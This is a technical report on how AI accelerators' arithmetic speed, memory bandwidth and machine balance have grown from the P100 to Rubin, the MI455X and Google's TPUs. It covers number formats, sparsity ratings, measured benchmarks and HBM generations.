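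Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep widening, partly because of cost. They report that the price of a gigabyte per second of HBM bandwidth rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks and denser DRAM are harder to manufacture. The price of the same bandwidth in DDR4 fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025. Their source for the HBM prices is a bank's research report from 2024, so the 2025 figure must be a forecast. All memory prices jumped in 2026, but they believe the prices of HBM and DDR4 bandwidth will keep diverging in the long term.

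Del Sozzo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the prices of whole GPUs. Bandwidth per GPU rose about 23% a year, but bandwidth per dollar rose only 5.6%, so buyers paid for most of the extra bandwidth through higher prices. Power use rose more slowly than prices. Bandwidth per watt improved by 19.4% a year, while 16-bit arithmetic per watt improved by 55.4%.

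## 8-bit and 4-bit formats, sparsity and speeds reached in tests

NVIDIA added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic to its matrix units with the H100 and 4-bit arithmetic with the next generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Each step raised the company's headline speeds much more than the speed in any single format. Peak arithmetic speed rose 29-fold from the A100 in 16-bit arithmetic to the B200 in 4-bit arithmetic. With both chips in 16-bit arithmetic, it rose only sevenfold, and memory bandwidth rose about fourfold.

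### Ratings of the H100, B200 and B300

NVIDIA publishes its B200 and B300 ratings as totals for a board of eight GPUs. The table below lists those totals divided by eight, along with the ratings for the main version of the H100. The dense rates match those in SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, which also lists a bandwidth of 8 TB/s for both the B200 and the B300.

| Accelerator and format | Dense peak (TFLOP/s) | Sparse peak (TFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | FLOP per byte, dense | FLOP per byte, sparse |
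|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 295 | 591 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 3,958 | 3.35 | 591 | 1,181 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,250 | 4,500 | 8 | 281 | 563 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4,500 | 9,000 | 8 | 563 | 1,125 |
| B200, 4-bit | 9,000 | 18,000 | 8 | 1,125 | 2,250 |
| B300, 16-bit | 2,250 | 4,500 | 8 | 281 | 563 |
| B300, 8-bit | 4,500 | 9,000 | 8 | 563 | 1,125 |
| B300, 4-bit | 13,500 | 18,000 | 8 | 1,688 | 2,250 |

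Machine balance in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic fell by 5% from the H100 to the B200, because bandwidth grew 2.4-fold and arithmetic speed only 2.3-fold. In FP32, it fell by more than half, from 20 to 9.4 FLOP per byte, because the FP32 rating rose only from 67 to 75 TFLOP/s. Machine balance rose only for programs that switched to 4-bit arithmetic.

Most of the B200's 2.3-fold gain over the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic came from putting two dies in one package. Each die is only 14% faster than an H100.

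These small changes in balance depend on the version of the chip. NVIDIA also sells the B200 and B300 in racks of 72, where they may use more power. SemiAnalysis lists the rack version of the B200 at 2,500 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic with the same bandwidth, or 313 FLOP per byte, so its balance rose by 6% from the H100 rather than falling. NVIDIA's article on the B300's design uses the higher ratings, with 4-bit speeds of 10,000 TFLOP/s for the B200 and 15,000 for the B300. The listed bandwidth also varies slightly. The datasheet for the NVIDIA DGX B300, a server with eight B300 GPUs, gives a total of 62 TB/s, or 7.75 TB/s per GPU.

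The B300 is 50% faster than the B200 in dense 4-bit arithmetic but much slower in INT8 and 64-bit. Its dense INT8 rate is about 190 TOPS, compared with 4,500 for the B200, and its 64-bit rate is 1.25 TFLOP/s, compared with 37. Machine balance measured in INT8 therefore falls from 591 operations per byte on the H100 to about 23 on the B300, although the B300 is faster than the H100 in every floating-point format that neural networks commonly use.

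### How a sparse rating doubles the headline figure

Since the A100, NVIDIA's matrix units have been able to skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern, called 2:4 sparsity. It works as follows:

1. The developers of a neural network set at least two of every four neighbouring weights to zero.
2. Software stores only the two remaining weights in each group, along with a record of their positions.
3. The matrix unit uses these positions to pick the two matching values from the other matrix, and does two multiply-adds instead of four.

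The multipliers themselves do not get any faster. NVIDIA counts all four multiply-adds, including the two that the chip skipped, so the rating doubles.

Sparsity also saves bandwidth, as NVIDIA pointed out when it introduced the feature, because one of the two matrices takes up about half as many bytes. Each remaining weight needs two extra bits to record which of four positions it came from, so four 16-bit weights shrink from 64 bits to 36. A program that spends nearly all its time reading weights could therefore run up to 1.8 times as fast.

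A network benefits from the higher rating only if it has been trimmed to fit the 2:4 pattern, which requires finding weights it can do without. NVIDIA's paper *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that most research had aimed to remove a much larger share of the weights, which makes it hard to keep networks accurate and to get large speedups on matrix hardware. The 2:4 pattern removes a smaller share.

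Tests on AMD hardware suggest that the full factor of two can be hard to reach even with suitable matrices. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) scores how much programs benefit from features of the MI300A, an AMD chip that combines a GPU with a CPU. Sparse multiplication scored 0.38–0.55, compared with 0.58–1.01 for FP8. The limit was how fast the chip could supply data to its matrix units.

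Mixing dense and sparse ratings in one dataset can add a spurious factor of two. NVIDIA mixes them in its projection that Rubin GPUs will serve ten times as many tokens as the B200. The footnote specifies sparse 4-bit arithmetic for Rubin and dense for the B200.

Halving a chip's sparse rating does not always give its dense rate. The B200 and B300 have the same sparse 4-bit rating, but the dense rate is half of that rating on the B200 and three-quarters of it on the B300. A dataset that derives dense rates by halving would miss the B300's 50% gain in dense 4-bit speed.

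### Best-format and fixed-format growth

The table compares the 80 GB A100 with the B200. Bandwidth grew 3.9-fold, from 2.04 to 8 TB/s, in every row. The A100's dense INT8 rate of 624 TOPS is half the sparse rate that NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, shows in his 2023 slides, *Hardware for Deep Learning*.

| Format on the A100 | Format on the B200 | Growth in arithmetic | Growth in machine balance |
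|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | FP32 | 3.8-fold | none |
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 7.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| INT8 | INT8 | 7.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| INT8 | FP4 | 14-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 16-bit | FP4 | 29-fold | 7.4-fold |
| 16-bit | FP4, sparse | 58-fold | 15-fold |

The chips came out about four years apart, so machine balance doubled every 4.5 years in 16-bit arithmetic, or every 1.4 years if the B200 is measured in dense FP4 instead. The B200 is four times as fast in dense FP4 as in 16-bit arithmetic because its designers halved the number of bits twice.

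Comparing the fastest dense format on each chip gives 14-fold growth rather than 29-fold, because the A100's fastest dense format in this table is INT8. The 29-fold figure is correct only for floating-point formats, since the A100 had no FP8. A user who moved from 16-bit training on an A100 to 4-bit arithmetic on a B200 gained access to 29 times the peak speed, but part of that gain came from accepting less precise numbers.

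The comparison also depends on which A100 is used. The B200's ratio of 16-bit arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth is only 1.4 times that of the 40 GB A100, which had less bandwidth than the 80 GB version.

NVIDIA advertises the B300 as having 7.5 times the performance of the H100, comparing 15,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 for the rack version of the B300 with about 2,000 in FP8 for the H100. In FP8, the B300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, and its bandwidth is 2.4 times as high. The remaining factor of three comes from the move to FP4. Halving the number of bits would be expected to double the speed, and the other factor of 1.5 is extra 4-bit speed that NVIDIA gave the B300.

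### Correcting for the size of each number

Machine balance in FLOP per byte ignores the memory traffic that narrow formats save. The correction is to multiply by the size of a number:

FLOP per number fetched = FLOP per byte × bytes per number

On the H100, going from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth from 295 to 591 FLOP per byte. But each number also shrinks from two bytes to one, so in either format the chip can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number.

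Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so NVIDIA's version of FP4, called NVFP4, stores an extra 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, plus one 32-bit factor for the whole matrix. These factors raise the average to about 4.5 bits per number, which is why NVIDIA puts the memory savings at about 1.8-fold compared with FP8 and up to 3.5-fold compared with FP16, rather than the twofold and fourfold savings that 4 bits alone would give.

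| Accelerator | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit, without scale factors | 4-bit, with scale factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 590 | 591 | – | – |
| B200 | 563 | 563 | 563 | 633 |
| B300 | 563 | 563 | 844 | 949 |

*Operations per number fetched, from dense ratings*

The correction cancels the effect of the format on the H100 and nearly cancels it on the B200, but not on the B300. The B300's dense FP4 rate is three times its FP8 rate, according to an NVIDIA article on the format, while FP4 numbers take up about half as much memory as FP8 numbers. The B300 can therefore do at least 50% more operations per number in FP4 than in FP8.

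Each weight in a language model takes part in two operations per token, so the multiplication becomes compute-bound when the batch size reaches half the number of operations the chip can do in the time it takes to read one weight. In 16 or 8 bits, that is 295 tokens on the H100 and 281 on the B200. On the B300 it rises to about 475 in NVFP4, so an operator needs a much larger batch to use the chip's extra 4-bit speed.

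The correction is fair when a program reads and writes all its data in the same format it uses for arithmetic. Language models often mix formats, which can make the result too high or too low.

Some operators store weights in four bits to save memory but convert them to 16 bits on the chip before multiplying. The arithmetic then runs at the 16-bit rate while each weight takes up only half a byte, which narrows the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth. On an H100, the multiplication becomes compute-bound at about 74 tokens instead of 295, ignoring the scale factors and the work of converting the weights.

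Stored context widens the gap between arithmetic and memory speed when only the weights are converted to fewer bits. To write each new token, a language model reads its weights and also the intermediate results it saved for all earlier tokens in the conversation, known as the KV cache. Each user has a different conversation, so batching lets users share the weights but not the cache. Suppose a model reads 100 GB of weights and 50 GB of cache at each step, all in 16-bit formats. Converting only the weights to four bits reduces the total from 150 GB to 75 GB. Memory traffic halves while the chip's arithmetic becomes four times as fast, so arithmetic speed doubles relative to the rate at which memory can supply the program's data.

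Results can also use more bits than inputs. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices entirely in 16-bit numbers has an arithmetic intensity of about 2,730 FLOP per byte. With 8-bit inputs and 16-bit results, the intensity rises by 50% to 4,096, whereas it would double if the results were also 8-bit. The difference hardly matters for matrices this large, because their intensity is far above any chip's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth, but it can matter for smaller ones.

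Epoch AI makes a similar adjustment when comparing chips with different formats. It multiplies peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, which gives bit-operations per second. For the H100, the result is about 15,800 trillion at both its 16-bit rate (989 × 16) and its 8-bit rate (1,979 × 8). For the B200, it is 36,000 trillion in the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Dividing bit-operations per second by bandwidth in bits per second gives operations per number fetched, so the unit already corrects for operand size.

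The B300 still has two scores, 36,000 trillion in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic and 54,000 trillion in FP4, so any comparison requires choosing one. Epoch AI reports that the B300's rack version has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100. That is much closer to the ratio between the B300's FP4 score and the P100's 16-bit score, about 177, than to the ratio between their 16-bit scores, 118. Memory bandwidth rose 11-fold between the same chips.

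### Gains over 32-bit arithmetic

In 2023, Epoch AI compared accelerators' speeds in narrow formats with their speeds in FP32. On average, matrix units were about 5 times as fast in TF32 as the accelerators were in FP32, 8 times in FP16, 13 times in INT8 and 18 times in INT4. The H100's gains were larger, at about 7 times in TF32, 15 times in FP16 and 30 times in INT8.

The averages probably come from somewhat different groups of chips, since not every chip supports every format. Epoch AI also left out chips that were no faster in a given format, so the averages describe the gain only for chips with circuits built for that format. They also include gains from matrix units, better instructions and other changes introduced with the narrower number formats.

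Epoch AI estimates that FP32 performance doubles every 2.3 years. At that pace, an eightfold gain equals almost seven years of growth, and an 18-fold gain almost ten. The gains are larger on NVIDIA's newer chips. The B200's 16-bit matrix rate is 30 times its FP32 rate, and the B300's FP4 rate is 180 times its FP32 rate.

### Dally's breakdown of a thousandfold gain

At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Dally presented a chart in which the speed of a single NVIDIA GPU rises about a thousandfold in ten years, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X to 4,000 trillion on the H100. It is a best-format series. The axis is labelled "Int 8 TOPS", but the K20X figure is for FP32, the V100's for FP16 and the H100's for FP8, and the A100 and H100 figures also assume sparsity. Dally divided the gain into four factors:

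| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Number formats | about 16 |
| Complex instructions, including those for matrix units | about 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | about 2.5 |
| Sparsity | about 2 |

The factor for complex instructions comes from matrix units using less energy to handle instructions and fetch their inputs. By Dally's estimates, this overhead takes 95% of the energy when an instruction does a single 16-bit multiply-add. The V100's matrix instruction, which does 128 operations, reduces it to about 21%, and a later 8-bit matrix instruction reduces it to 16%.

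In a 2026 talk in the National University of Singapore's *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally extended the chart to the B200's generation, bringing the gain to 5,000-fold in 12 years. Dally attributes a factor of 32 to number formats, 3 to manufacturing, 2 to sparsity and another 2 to the use of two dies, which NVIDIA counts as one GPU. That leaves a factor of about 13 for complex instructions. Number formats contribute the most because, as Dally explained, halving the bits saves about three-quarters of the energy of a multiplication.

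NVIDIA's ratings suggest a different split. In FP32, without narrow formats, matrix units or sparsity, the H100 is 17 times as fast as the K20X. These three together therefore account for a factor of 59 on the H100, while Dally's figures imply 400. Dally estimated the contribution of manufacturing from performance per watt, whereas the ratings also include gains from bigger chips that use more power. By either method, formats, instructions and sparsity made a larger difference than everything else.

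The 17-fold gain in FP32 works out to 1.8-fold growth every two years, the same rate Epoch AI found among 45 accelerators. The thousandfold gain works out to fourfold growth every two years.

The choice has an even larger effect on machine balance. The M40, the second GPU on Dally's chart, had a balance of 24 FLOP per byte in FP32. The H100's balance is 1,181 at the sparse FP8 rate used in the chart, about 50 times as high, but 20 in FP32, slightly lower than the M40's.

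### How long new formats take to be adopted

An accelerator's rated speed in a new format is a poor guide to ordinary use until developers adopt that format. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) looked at which formats developers used to train notable AI models. FP16 and BF16 each gained some users in the first two years, were used for half of the models after about three, and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it could be the standard for training by about 2028. Four-bit training may come later, but keeping it stable is difficult.

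Epoch AI started with 837 models released between 2008 and 2025 and used a language model to search their technical reports and code for the number format. The search found it for 272 of them. Researchers checked 194 results by hand and found eight errors. A more serious problem is that the developers of many leading recent models publish few details about training. The models that use new formats early tend to be among the largest, so the data may make adoption look slower than it was.

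The study covers only training. Finished models can usually run at lower precision than training requires, and NVIDIA intends FP4 largely for running them. For training, though, a best-format series includes the speed gain from a faster format several years before most users adopt it.

### Speeds reached in matrix multiplication

In tests of matrix multiplication alone, there is little sign that newer NVIDIA GPUs reach a smaller share of their peak ratings than older ones. If they did, peak ratings would also exaggerate how much the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has grown. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the H100 at about 80–85% of its rating. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, measured about 86% on the B200 in both FP8 and FP4.

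AMD's MI300X has done worse in tests. SemiAnalysis lists its speed in 16-bit arithmetic as 1,307 TFLOP/s and its memory bandwidth as 5.3 TB/s, or 247 FLOP per byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites an independent test in which the chip reached only about 620 TFLOP/s, less than half the listed speed, and attributes the shortfall to AMD's immature software.

| Accelerator | Format | Dense rating (TFLOP/s) | Reached (TFLOP/s) | Share |
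|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 989 | 790–840 | 80–85% |
| B200 | FP8 | 4,500 | 3,851 | 86% |
| B200 | FP4 | 9,000 | 7,700 | 86% |
| MI300X | BF16 | 1,307 | about 620 | 47% |

The rated peak depends partly on how it is defined. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran calculated the B200's peak from its clock rate, and the chip reached about 96% of that figure.

Results also depend on the software and matrix size. *Introducing Milabench* (2024) compares the A100, H100, MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 2. In its synthetic FP16 test, the H100 and MI300X performed about the same, although the MI300X is rated 32% faster. *GPU-Portable Real-Space Density Functional Theory Implementation on Unified-Memory Architectures* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's GH200, which pairs an H100-generation GPU with a CPU, reached 99% of its peak on large square matrices, apparently in 64-bit arithmetic. AMD's MI300A reached 86%.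 Both lost about 20 TFLOP/s when the matrix size was not a power of two, which is common in real simulations.

### Measured bandwidth and the measured gap

Measured memory bandwidth falls short of the ratings by similar amounts. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) reports 1,490 GB/s in a copying test on the RTX PRO 6000, or 83% of the rated 1,792 GB/s. The card is a workstation model from the B200's generation. NVIDIA reported up to 95% for the V100. If the B200 also delivers 83–95% of its rated bandwidth, its measured balance in FP8 would be about 510–580 FLOP per byte, close to the 563 calculated from its ratings.

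On NVIDIA's chips, measured growth in the gap should therefore be close to rated growth, as long as the format stays the same. The MI300X's measured balance is probably about half its rated balance, but much of that difference could disappear as AMD's software improves.

*Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* reports arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth measured on two generations of AMD chips, which allows a direct test of how each has grown. The MI300A reached 565 TFLOP/s in FP16, 1,080 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 3.26 TB/s on the STREAM Triad benchmark. The table compares it with both GPU dies of its predecessor, the MI250X. The MI250X's 64-bit figure is calculated from the speed of one die.

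| Measurement | MI300A relative to MI250X | Change in the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM Triad bandwidth | 1.58 | – |
| 64-bit matrix multiplication | 1.33 | 16% lower |
| FP16 matrix multiplication | 1.20–2.15 | 24% lower to 36% higher |
| Matrix multiplication with FP8 on the MI300A | 3.95 | 2.5 times as high |

Number formats affect measured speeds as well as rated ones. FP8 was 1.92 times as fast as FP16 on the MI300A, nearly the full factor of two. In 64-bit arithmetic, the gap narrowed.

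### Complete programs

Complete programs gain less from faster arithmetic than matrix multiplication does. On the MI300A, a standard benchmark that solves large systems of equations using FP16 reached 61% of the speed measured for matrix multiplication alone, and only at the largest problem size. Epoch AI cites a typical range of 20–70% of peak speed for training neural networks.

Software accounts for part of the measured growth in NVIDIA's MLPerf benchmark results. According to Dally, the H100 ran some training programs up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had in its first results, two and a half years earlier. Better software alone had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast over that period. If both maximums come from the same program, the new chip contributed a factor of about 2.7. That is less than the 3.2-fold increase in 16-bit ratings but more than the 1.6-fold increase in bandwidth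 over the 80 GB A100.

Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran compared the B200 with the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory bandwidth. The B200 has 2.3 times the H200's rated 16-bit arithmetic speed and 1.7 times its bandwidth. The B200 trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, 1.85 times as fast and a language model with 1.3 billion parameters 1.55 times as fast. Both gains are closer to the increase in bandwidth than to the increase in arithmetic speed, although this alone does not prove that memory bandwidth limited training speed.

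The B300's higher rating can mean little for programs that do not use the new format. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, ran the same programs on servers with eight B200s and servers with eight B300s. A language model with 70 billion parameters ran 24–27% faster on the B200s, and some image-recognition networks ran three to almost six times as fast. But ViT-Large, an image model that consists mostly of a few large matrix multiplications, ran 21% faster on the B300s.

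The language models ran in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, so the B300's extra FP4 speed could not help them. But the two chips have the same 8-bit and 16-bit ratings and about the same bandwidth, so these figures cannot explain why the B300 was slower. On the image networks where it did worst, it used only 36–53% of its power limit, which suggests that its circuits were often idle. Zand and colleagues suspect either delays in launching many small tasks or immature software, but there is not enough data to tell which. Two B300 servers running different versions of the same software differed by a factor of 2.1 in the time the model took to begin its answer.

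Switching to a narrower format did not reliably increase speed. On the B200, FP8 has twice the peak speed of BF16 and halves the size of the weights, yet the 70-billion-parameter model ran slightly faster in BF16.

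## 2024 to 2026: HBM3E, HBM4 and the newest chips

NVIDIA's H200, which followed the H100, has the same arithmetic speed but larger, faster memory. SemiAnalysis lists both chips at 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, but the H200 has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth instead of 3.35 TB/s. Machine balance in 16-bit arithmetic therefore fell from 295 to 206 FLOP per byte. A program limited by arithmetic runs no faster on the H200, but a language model with 70 GB of weights can generate up to 69 tokens a second for a single user, compared with up to 48 on the H100.

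Memory bandwidth rose 5.7-fold from NVIDIA's H100 in 2022 to its Rubin GPU in 2026, while 16-bit arithmetic speed rose fourfold. The gap has therefore narrowed for 16-bit arithmetic, but it is still widening for 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

### What HBM3E and HBM4 changed

HBM bandwidth is the number of data pins times the rate of each pin, so designers can raise it with wider stacks, faster pins or more stacks. HBM3E, the memory on Google's Ironwood TPU and AMD's MI355X, has the same 1,024-bit interface as earlier HBM but faster pins. Siemens (2026) gives typical rates of 9.2 to 9.8 Gbit/s per pin and a bandwidth of over 1.2 TB/s per stack.

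HBM4 doubled the width of the interface to 2,048 bits. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published the specification in April 2025. JEDEC's announcement on Business Wire gives a rate of up to 8 Gbit/s per pin, which works out to 2 TB/s per stack. Typical HBM3E pins are faster than that, so all of the extra bandwidth comes from the wider interface.

Memory makers soon went beyond the standard. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin*, Micron's stacks run at over 11 Gbit/s per pin and deliver more than 2.8 TB/s, 2.3 times as much as the company's HBM3E. Accelerators run their memory below those speeds. The pin rates below are calculated from each chip's rated bandwidth, except the MI355X's, which ServeTheHome reports.

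| Accelerator | Memory | Stacks | Data wires | Rate per pin (Gbit/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | HBM3 | 5 | 5,120 | 5.2 | 3.35 |
| Ironwood | HBM3E | 8 | 8,192 | 7.2 | 7.38 |
| MI355X | HBM3E | 8 | 8,192 | 8 | 8 |
| Rubin | HBM4 | 8 | 16,384 | 9.4 | 19.2 |
| MI455X | HBM4 | 12 | 24,576 | 7.6 | 23.3 |

AMD and NVIDIA increased bandwidth with HBM4 in different ways. AMD went from eight stacks to twelve, which together with the wider interface gave the MI455X three times as many data wires as the MI355X. ServeTheHome points out that the extra wires account for all of the gain in bandwidth, because the pins became slightly slower. NVIDIA stayed with eight stacks and asked its suppliers for faster pins.

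NVIDIA's bandwidth growth also now comes more from wider memory interfaces than from faster pins. From the P100 to the H100, the interface became only 1.25 times as wide, while the pins became 3.7 times as fast. From the H100 to Rubin, the interface became 3.2 times as wide and the pins 1.8 times as fast. Every version of HBM before HBM4 had 1,024 data wires per stack, so designers cannot count on doubling that width in each generation.

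### Specifications that changed before launch

NVIDIA advertised 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth for Rubin at its GTC conference in 2025, then raised this to 20.5 and later to 22 TB/s. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to competition from AMD's MI400 series. NVIDIA asked DRAM suppliers for pin speeds well above the JEDEC figure, but the suppliers had trouble reaching them, so SemiAnalysis expected the first Rubin GPUs to deliver closer to 20 TB/s.

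The final figure is slightly lower still. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported at the end of October that NVIDIA had quietly edited its specifications. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, NVIDIA lowered the listed memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s and left the arithmetic speed unchanged.

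These revisions are large enough to reverse a trend. With Rubin's current 16-bit rating of 4,000 TFLOP/s, machine balance is 308 FLOP per byte at 13 TB/s, 182 at 22 TB/s and 208 at 19.2 TB/s. A dataset that still used the first announced bandwidth, 13 TB/s, would show a slight rise in machine balance from the H100 to Rubin, but at 19.2 TB/s the balance fell by 29%.

The version of Rubin for eight-GPU servers lost more memory bandwidth. PCWPlus gives the total for all eight GPUs as 130 TB/s (about 16 TB/s per GPU), down from 176 TB/s. If these GPUs have the same arithmetic speed as the ones in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, their 16-bit balance is about 246 FLOP per byte.

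AMD, by contrast, raised its bandwidth rating. Mujtaba reported 19.6 TB/s in *AMD's Next-Gen Instinct MI400 Accelerator Doubles The Compute To 40 PFLOPs* when AMD previewed the series, but AMD now rates the MI455X at 23.3 TB/s. Jon Peddie Research describes an AMD comparison in which the MI455X and Rubin have roughly equal bandwidth. That was true when Rubin was rated at 22 TB/s, but the MI455X's rating is now 21% higher than Rubin's.

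### Chips on the market

Rubin and the MI455X are the newest accelerators covered here that have reached the market. NVIDIA says its Rubin racks are in full production and already running at cloud companies including CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. AMD gives 23 July 2026 as the MI455X's launch date. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists Ironwood and its predecessor, the TPU v6e (Trillium), as generally available.

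The table below uses the makers' final dense ratings for Rubin, the MI455X and most of the TPUs. The figures for the H200 and the older AMD chips come from SemiAnalysis, and those for the TPU v5e come from StorageReview.

| Accelerator | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit peak | 4-bit peak | Bandwidth (TB/s) | FLOP per byte, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 4.8 | 206 | 412 | – |
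| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 19.2 | 208 | 911 | 1,823 |
| MI300X | 1,307 | 2,615 | – | 5.3 | 247 | 493 | – |
| MI325X | 1,307 | 2,615 | – | 6 | 218 | 436 | – |
| MI355X | 2,516 | 5,033 | 10,066 | 8 | 315 | 629 | 1,258 |
| MI455X | 5,000 | 20,100 | 40,300 | 23.3 | 215 | 863 | 1,730 |
| TPU v5e | 197 | 394 | – | 0.8 | 246 | 493 | – |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 918 | – | 2.77 | 166 | 332 | – |
| TPU v6e | 918 | 1,836 | – | 1.64 | 560 | 1,121 | – |
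| Ironwood | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | 7.38 | 313 | 625 | – |

The 8-bit rates of the three older TPUs are for INT8. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists the same peak rate for FP8 as for BF16 on the v5p and v6e, so Ironwood's FP8 peak is about five times the v6e's FP8 peak but only 2.5 times its INT8 peak.

Rubin's headline figure of 50,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 is a sparse rating. It is 24% higher than the MI455X's FP4 rating of 40,300 TFLOP/s, but Rubin's dense rating is 13% lower than the MI455X figure.

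On the H200 and MI355X, 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit. On Rubin it is 4.4 times as fast, and on the MI455X four times. AMD says that the MI455X does up to four times as many operations per clock cycle as the MI355X in FP8 and FP4, but only up to twice as many in other formats. Nvidia and AMD put most of their new arithmetic capacity into the narrow formats, which is why 16-bit balance fell by about a third from the MI355X to the MI455X while 8-bit balance rose by 37%. Memory bandwidth is therefore relatively high compared with arithmetic speed for developers who still train in BF16, and relatively low for those who use FP8.

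AMD's MI325X has the same arithmetic speed as the MI300X and 13% more bandwidth, a change similar to the H200's but smaller. This lowered its balance to about that of the MI455X in 16-bit arithmetic.

Google's series is harder to read because it contains two kinds of chip. StorageReview describes the "e" chips as designed for efficiency and for running trained models, and the "p" chips for training large models. From v5e to v6e, arithmetic speed rose 4.7-fold while bandwidth only doubled, so the v6e has by far the highest 16-bit balance in the table. If both kinds are treated as one series in order of release, the balance more than triples from v5p to v6e and then nearly halves with Ironwood.

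Ironwood has 8.4 times the BF16 arithmetic speed of the TPU v4 and six times the bandwidth, so its ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth is 40% higher, at 313 FLOP per byte compared with 224. Wccftech reports a more than 16-fold increase in arithmetic speed, but that figure compares BF16 on the v4 with FP8 on Ironwood.

### Announced chips

Google Cloud lists its eighth-generation TPUs as "coming soon". They include the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for running models. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) compare them using only FP4 ratings in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*. Google added the TPU 8i Max in November, according to Google Cloud's *Our newest TPUs* (2026). AMD's MI430X, a chip for scientific computing, is due to ship in the first half of 2027, according to Jon Peddie Research.

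| Announced accelerator | 4-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | FLOP per byte, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | 12,600 | 6.53 | 1,930 |
| TPU 8i | 10,100 | 8.60 | 1,174 |
| TPU 8i Max | 20,200 | 17.2 | 1,174 |
| MI430X | 9,200 | 23.3 | 395 |

*The figures for the TPU 8i Max are twice those of the TPU 8i, as Google describes it.*

The 8t has 25% more arithmetic speed than the 8i but 24% less bandwidth. It also has 12% less bandwidth than Ironwood. This tradeoff suits training, which depends less on bandwidth than generating text does.

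Gupta and Mugazambi say that FP4 doubles the speed of the matrix units in the 8t, Google's training chip. If they mean twice the FP8 rate, and the same is true of the 8i, Google's chip for running models, the ratio of 8-bit arithmetic to memory bandwidth rose from 625 FLOP per byte on Ironwood to about 965 on the 8t but fell slightly, to about 587, on the 8i.

FP4, which they also present as a way around the bandwidth bottleneck, makes programs faster. It doubles both arithmetic speed and the number of weights the memory delivers per second, so the balance between the two stays the same.

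The MI430X is an even clearer example of a maker choosing a chip's balance of arithmetic to bandwidth. AMD gives it the same bandwidth as the MI455X but less than a quarter of the FP4 speed. In exchange, it reaches 288 TFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, while the MI455X reaches 5. Its 64-bit balance is therefore about 12 FLOP per byte, compared with 0.2 for the MI455X.

### Ten years of growth, from the P100 to Rubin

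The eight NVIDIA GPUs in the next table, from the P100 to Rubin, all use HBM, so none of the growth between them comes from switching to a different kind of memory. The table gives each chip's balance in 16-bit arithmetic and in its fastest dense floating-point format.

| Accelerator | Year | FLOP per byte, 16-bit | Fastest format | FLOP per byte, fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 29 | 16-bit | 29 |
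| V100 | 2017 | 139 | 16-bit | 139 |
| A100 80 GB | 2020 | 153 | 16-bit | 153 |
| H100 | 2022 | 295 | FP8 | 591 |
| H200 | 2024 | 206 | FP8 | 412 |
| B200 | 2024 | 281 | FP4 | 1,125 |
| B300 | 2025 | 281 | FP4 | 1,688 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 208 | FP4 | 1,823 |

The H100 came out about six and a half years after the P100, and Rubin about four years after the H100. This gives the following growth rates, each as a multiple per two years:

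| Quantity | 2016 to 2022 | 2022 to 2026 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed, 16-bit | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Arithmetic speed, fastest format | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Machine balance, 16-bit | 2.0 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| Machine balance, fastest format | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

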